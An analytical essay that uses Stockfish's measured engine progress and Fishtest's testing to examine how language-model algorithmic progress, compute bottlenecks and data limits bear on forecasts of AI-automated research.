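Paul Christiano asked for chess data because he wanted to know how fast AI will improve once AI systems do much of the research and the total effort grows enormously. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, he conceded that other fields have more in common with future AI. But chess engines have an unusually long history, and people have measured them the same way throughout.

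One critic in the comments thought these advantages made chess misleading. A problem has a long history only if nobody solves it quickly, so a field chosen for its long, consistent record has probably made slow, steady progress. The critic wrote that for some problems a single paper had reduced the computing power needed by 20 orders of magnitude, while chess had seen only "a slow accumulation of little tricks". Christiano replied that machine learning progressed in the same way as chess. He knew of very few huge leaps on problems that people already cared about, because researchers had usually found the breakthroughs before the problem mattered.

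His argument doesn't require chess to be typical. If doubling the research effort doubles performance in several different fields, that is some evidence that it will do the same for neural networks. If such returns turn out to be rare, he would doubt that they can last in AI, even if he had seen them there for a while. He was just as interested in data on factoring large numbers or on SAT solvers as in data on chess.

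Stockfish had adopted NNUE the year before, so the critic was wrong that chess had seen no breakthroughs. But one breakthrough in a decade is almost no evidence of how often breakthroughs occur. The chess record is therefore much better evidence about small improvements than about breakthroughs.

Another commenter argued that neural networks had changed the field. The Go program KataGo, running on one processor core with almost no search, played at a level that older programs could not reach even on large computing clusters. The commenter credited hardware that had made networks practical, not new algorithms. Christiano answered that he had seen no evidence that neural network research follows different rules from other software research. Researchers have since measured how improvements to language models behave, which makes it possible to check some of these claims.

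### One agreed measure

In language modelling, the closest equivalent to a chess result is a model's loss on unseen text. This measure is precise and hard to dispute as long as everyone uses the same text. But it can't easily show which of two collections of training text is better, because a model usually does better on text that resembles what it was trained on. Partly for this reason, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran no experiments on data for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They also point out that some valuable changes barely affect how much computation a model needs to reach a given loss. These include changes that make training less likely to fail or that teach a trained model to follow instructions.

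A model with a lower loss isn't always more useful either. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 1.2 billion parameters trained with AdamW, the usual optimizer, and the newer Muon. The Muon model reached a lower loss but averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks, while the AdamW model averaged 67.15%.

AI has no single lasting measure of progress, so even the overall speed of progress is uncertain. Epoch AI's 2026 review of AI software progress collected estimates of how much the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year. Including their error ranges, the estimates ran from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300. The reviewer's own guess was a factor of about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The two estimates of the yearly efficiency gain for Stockfish 3 to 13 were much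 closer together, at 56% and 44%.

### What one trial costs

A training experiment can take very little compute if the model is small, but testing whether a change will help a frontier model takes far more. The largest models in use in early 2025 took around 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train. Companies don't publish how large their tests of new methods are, but one outside guess is that they are within a factor of 100 of full size.

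The table uses that guess and assumes that a GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour, roughly the price in early 2025. It also assumes an hour on one processor core costs 2 cents, although volunteers donate Fishtest's processor time.

| Experiment | Computing time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve runs of the nanoGPT speedrun | 2 GPU-hours | $4 |
| Both tests of Hirsch's null-move patch | 5,500 core-hours | $110 |
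| One long run of a model with 1.2 billion parameters | 970 GPU-hours | $1,900 |
| One run at a hundredth of frontier scale | 700,000 GPU-hours | $1.4 million |

The third row describes the longest runs by Wen and colleagues, who trained their largest models on 193 billion tokens (word fragments). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so each run took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations.

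For the price of the last run, Fishtest could run tests as long as Hirsch's on nearly 13,000 patches, about as many changes as Stockfish's developers tried for version 15. Frontier model developers may also need a second run without the change for comparison.

Developers need fewer training runs than chess games to detect a small gain, but they can't stop a run early as safely as an SPRT stops a match. Stopping a match early only makes the sample of games smaller, but a half-trained model is at a different stage of learning from a finished one. Wen and colleagues found that two optimizers' loss curves can cross several times near the end of training, so the one ahead halfway through may finish behind.

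### From small models to large ones

Stockfish's developers have to assume that their test results carry over to tournament games, in which an engine may examine thousands of times as many positions. The gap between a low-compute language model and a frontier model is larger. A model from early 2025 used about 70,000 times as much computation as the one in the third row of the table.

Optimizers show how a gain can shrink along the way. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, although they tried only a few of the optimizers at the largest size. On the smaller models they tuned every optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time and keeping the new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They then calculated

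speedup = tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss / tokens the other optimizer needs

The largest speedup was 1.4 times, on the smallest models. At 1.2 billion parameters it was only about 1.1 times. The extrapolation to 7 billion parameters predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW.

Many of the earlier claims also relied on comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW baseline. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made training with AdamW up to twice as fast. Fishtest largely avoids this problem, because every patch has to beat the current official version, which contributors have been tuning for years.

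*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) disputes that the gains have to shrink. Muon belongs to a family of optimizers that treat a layer's weights as one table instead of adjusting each weight separately. According to the paper, the family keeps its advantage on larger models if researchers adjust its settings correctly as the model grows, for example by reducing the weight decay in proportion to the width of the layers. The paper also cites a study in which Muon stayed about twice as fast as AdamW from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

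The dispute is hard to settle from these results, because Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings at 1.2 billion parameters from smaller models and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. If the predictions were worse for Muon, the results would understate its speedup. But a developer with a fixed budget faces the same difficulty, so an optimizer that needs more careful tuning at each size is a riskier choice for an expensive run.

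Other ideas fail, and nobody has traced their failure to bad settings. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Conversely, training a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, but it became very important once models were more capable.

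A small test can still identify some changes whose main benefit comes at larger scale. Until 2017 many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time. Nearly all later models are transformers, which can relate any two tokens directly. In the small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a fairly poor loss and 29 times as much to reach a better one. A test on small models would therefore have easily accepted the transformer but badly underestimated its value.

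Such a test would not have found a better way to divide computation between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most additional computation to make models larger. Two years later, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. The two rules give almost the same result at the scale Kaplan's group tested and differ only in larger runs. Geschwentner's reduction terms, tuned in short games, were a similar mistake, but Stockfish's developers corrected it within eight days.

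Improvements to a chess engine can also yield larger gains with more computing power. Stockfish 17's advantage over Stockfish 14 seems to widen in slower games. Both versions use a neural network, and most of the work between them consisted of small patches and better networks. So a benefit that grows with scale doesn't have to come from one large invention.

### Gains that overlap

An improvement may work on a large model but add little to the improvements already there. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by measuring several changes separately and then together. If the gains had been independent, a transformer with all of them would have needed 21.7 times less computation than the LSTM, but the actual factor was 7.9. On a logarithmic scale, which is how Elo treats gains in efficiency, the combined improvement was about a third smaller than expected.

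The gains reported in Stockfish's commit messages add up to more than the difference between releases. But each patch plays against a version that already contains the earlier ones, so a patch that only duplicates an older rule will probably fail. AI developers can also test each change on top of the earlier ones, but at over a million dollars per run, they may have to combine several changes in one run without learning which ones helped.

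Changes can also conflict in the code. One may save time by keeping a model's intermediate values in one format, while another needs them in a different format. Somebody then has to drop one of the changes or redesign both. Critics of fast forecasts argue that resolving such conflicts requires people who understand the whole system, and that even a large company has few of them.

### Work that strangers can share

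Volunteers can run Stockfish's test games on home computers because each game needs only one machine and doesn't depend on the others. A large training run keeps thousands of GPUs in constant communication, so a company can't divide it among volunteers in the same way. The company also has commercial reasons not to show outsiders the code they would be testing.

Strangers can still contribute ideas that they have tested on small models. Keller Jordan, who started the nanoGPT speedrun, introduced the Muon optimizer with colleagues in 2024. By 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used a variant of Muon to train its large model Kimi K2. Wen and colleagues call this a notable exception to the industry's reliance on AdamW. Moonshot paid for the expensive large-scale test after the public had done the cheaper tests on small models.

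Another problem with adding researchers is that many of them will have the same ideas. A common way to model this is to raise the number of workers to a power below 1. With an exponent of 0.4, among the most pessimistic values in use, 50 times as many workers achieve as much as the original number working about 5 times as fast. Erdil and colleagues' exponent (λ) for Fishtest is almost the same, at 0.39. It describes the effect of adding tests rather than people, but it suggests that the pessimistic value is realistic even where the work is very easy to divide.

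### Small tricks and large changes in language models

Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better methods had reduced the computation needed for a given performance about 20,000-fold in nine years. They credited the transformer with a factor of 7. On a logarithmic scale that is

ln 7 / ln 20,000 ≈ 20%

of the total, or nearly two years of progress. By this estimate the transformer looks much like NNUE, which also brought about two years of ordinary progress at once, with smaller gains supplying most of the rest.

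Gundlach and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion because they let the transformer's advantage grow with the size of the training run. They extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, replacing the LSTM with a transformer saves a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule a further 3.7. All the other changes in their total contribute only 2.6:

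352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Their more exact total is 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of it and the Chinchilla rule for another 16%. If this is right, using two inventions in ever larger training runs produced much of the progress that looked like the result of a steady stream of inventions.

Measured progress then also depends on the baseline model. If developers keep training the same kind of improved transformer with more computation each year, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer. Christiano had proposed his two chess matches to expose the same effect.

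These figures come from very small models. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM 20.5 million, so the main result extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs and that better settings might reduce the gap. Epoch AI's review quotes a total above 20,000, apparently from an earlier version of the study and for a somewhat larger training run, which shows how sensitive the result is. The reviewer also notes that models improved during the previous year although training computation grew little, so growth in computing power can't explain the improvement.

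Better data may be the missing factor. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that forecasters have credited algorithms with gains that came from better training text. Developers once trained on lightly filtered web pages, but now they select and rewrite text, and often generate it with a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example of a model that learned from a stronger one, kept 97% of the stronger model's ability with 3% of the training computation.

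Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea on small models by varying the recipe and the text separately. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, a recent open model. The text ranged from about 9 billion tokens of pages linked on Reddit to a much larger collection filtered by a trained program. The newer text helped more than the newer recipe, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that all the work on models mattered much less.

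Their result is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the largest change to the models. Small experiments would also miss much of the benefit of any change that helps more at larger scale. Together the two studies suggest that between such changes, improvements to the model itself have been modest and improvements to the data have been important.

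The table compares these sources of progress with events in Stockfish's history.

| Source of progress | Estimated saving in computation | On larger models | Closest case in Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better normalization, activation functions and position encoding | Less than 2× each | About the same | Ordinary patches |
| New optimizers | 1.1× to 1.4× | Shrinks, though this is disputed | Patches that help mainly in fast games |
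| Transformer instead of LSTM | 352× at 2023 scale | Grows | NNUE |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7× at 2023 scale | Grows | Values retuned for slow games |
| Better training text | Uncertain, perhaps 3× or much more | Unclear | Training on Leela's games |
| Training models to reason | About 10× on some benchmarks | Needs a capable model | None |

Like NNUE, the transformer replaced a central part of the system and made many smaller improvements possible. But NNUE's full value was already visible in ten-second games. In this respect, the transformer is more like the larger networks of 2023, which passed testing only in slower games or on more threads.

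Better data consists of many small improvements, like the patches, but together they may have contributed as much as a new architecture, so it fits neither pattern well. Stockfish's use of Leela's games is similar, except that Fishtest could still measure the result by playing chess. Reasoning let models do things that earlier ones could not. It has no counterpart in Stockfish, because a chess engine always has the same task.

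### Slow companies and limits on experiments

Even if gains are available, finding them takes both ideas and computing power for experiments. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed a thought experiment in which AI systems supply far more ideas while computing power stays the same. He imagined three companies, each with total computing power equivalent to 10 million years of work by one H100 GPU.

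| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Typical of a frontier company | A mixture, with some of the best | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 GPUs | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so one calendar year feels like 50 to them. Greenblatt expects that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar to the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, or larger, so it should speed up progress at least as much. His best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks that losing so much labour would cripple a company, but that gaining as much would hardly help,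 has to explain why today's companies happen to be exactly at the point where more labour stops being useful.

One reply is that SlowCorp would fail because it has no experience of working with 625,000 GPUs per researcher, rather than because it has too few researchers. A company that had always worked under such conditions would have automated its searches for good settings years ago, and might do fairly well. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much the missing labour matters, and so how much additional labour would help.

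Others question whether total computing power is what should be held equal. If researchers learn mainly from experiments close to frontier scale, AutomatedCorp can't run more of them than NormalCorp, however long its staff think about each one. Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. He estimated that training with a thousandth of the computation would set it back a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which fast research might soon recover. But this works only if researchers can find the methods that matter by using small models, and training for reasoning might never have looked useful on a model like GPT-2.

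Fishtest gives a rough idea of how far better ideas can replace computing power. In the earlier example with 1,000 submitted patches, about four fifths of the computing time went to patches that failed. Contributors who proposed only successful patches, with the same average gain, would therefore speed up progress about fivefold on the same computers. A twentyfold speedup would also require patches with larger gains, which take less testing because a larger gain shows up in fewer games. So the fivefold limit applies only if good researchers find the same kind of small improvement as everyone else.

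Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the shortage of computing power one of the strongest objections to runaway progress. A Forethought report from the previous month had suggested several ways around it. More efficient training reduces the computation that experiments need, an advantage that chess lacks. OpenAI had also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. AI researchers might also design experiments more carefully, notice errors before a run begins and stop it once they have the answer.

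These workarounds have limits. Predicting how a known method will behave on a larger model is easier than predicting which of two new methods will be better. The savings from efficient training disappear if developers use them to build larger models and then need experiments at the new size. Forethought suggests that researchers may have found easy improvements at each new scale because nobody had worked there before. If so, researchers with a fixed amount of hardware would run out of new scales, and progress would become harder more quickly than past data suggest.

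Epoch AI's review finds errors on both sides of this debate. Many estimates of r assume that software reduces the computation needed by a factor of 3 a year. If the true factor is 10, a simple calculation based on growth rates would roughly double r. But in the same estimates, savings that may have come from larger training runs are counted as results of research effort, which makes r too high. The reviewer now considers runaway progress less likely but doesn't rule it out, and notes that better data might allow rapid gains on fixed hardware.

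Data could also become a limit. Stockfish's contributors can produce as many new positions as their computers can score, and the rules of chess determine the result of every game. An AI system learning an ordinary job may need records of people doing it, and it doesn't always get reliable feedback on its work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that developers would need millions of such records for every occupation, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating.
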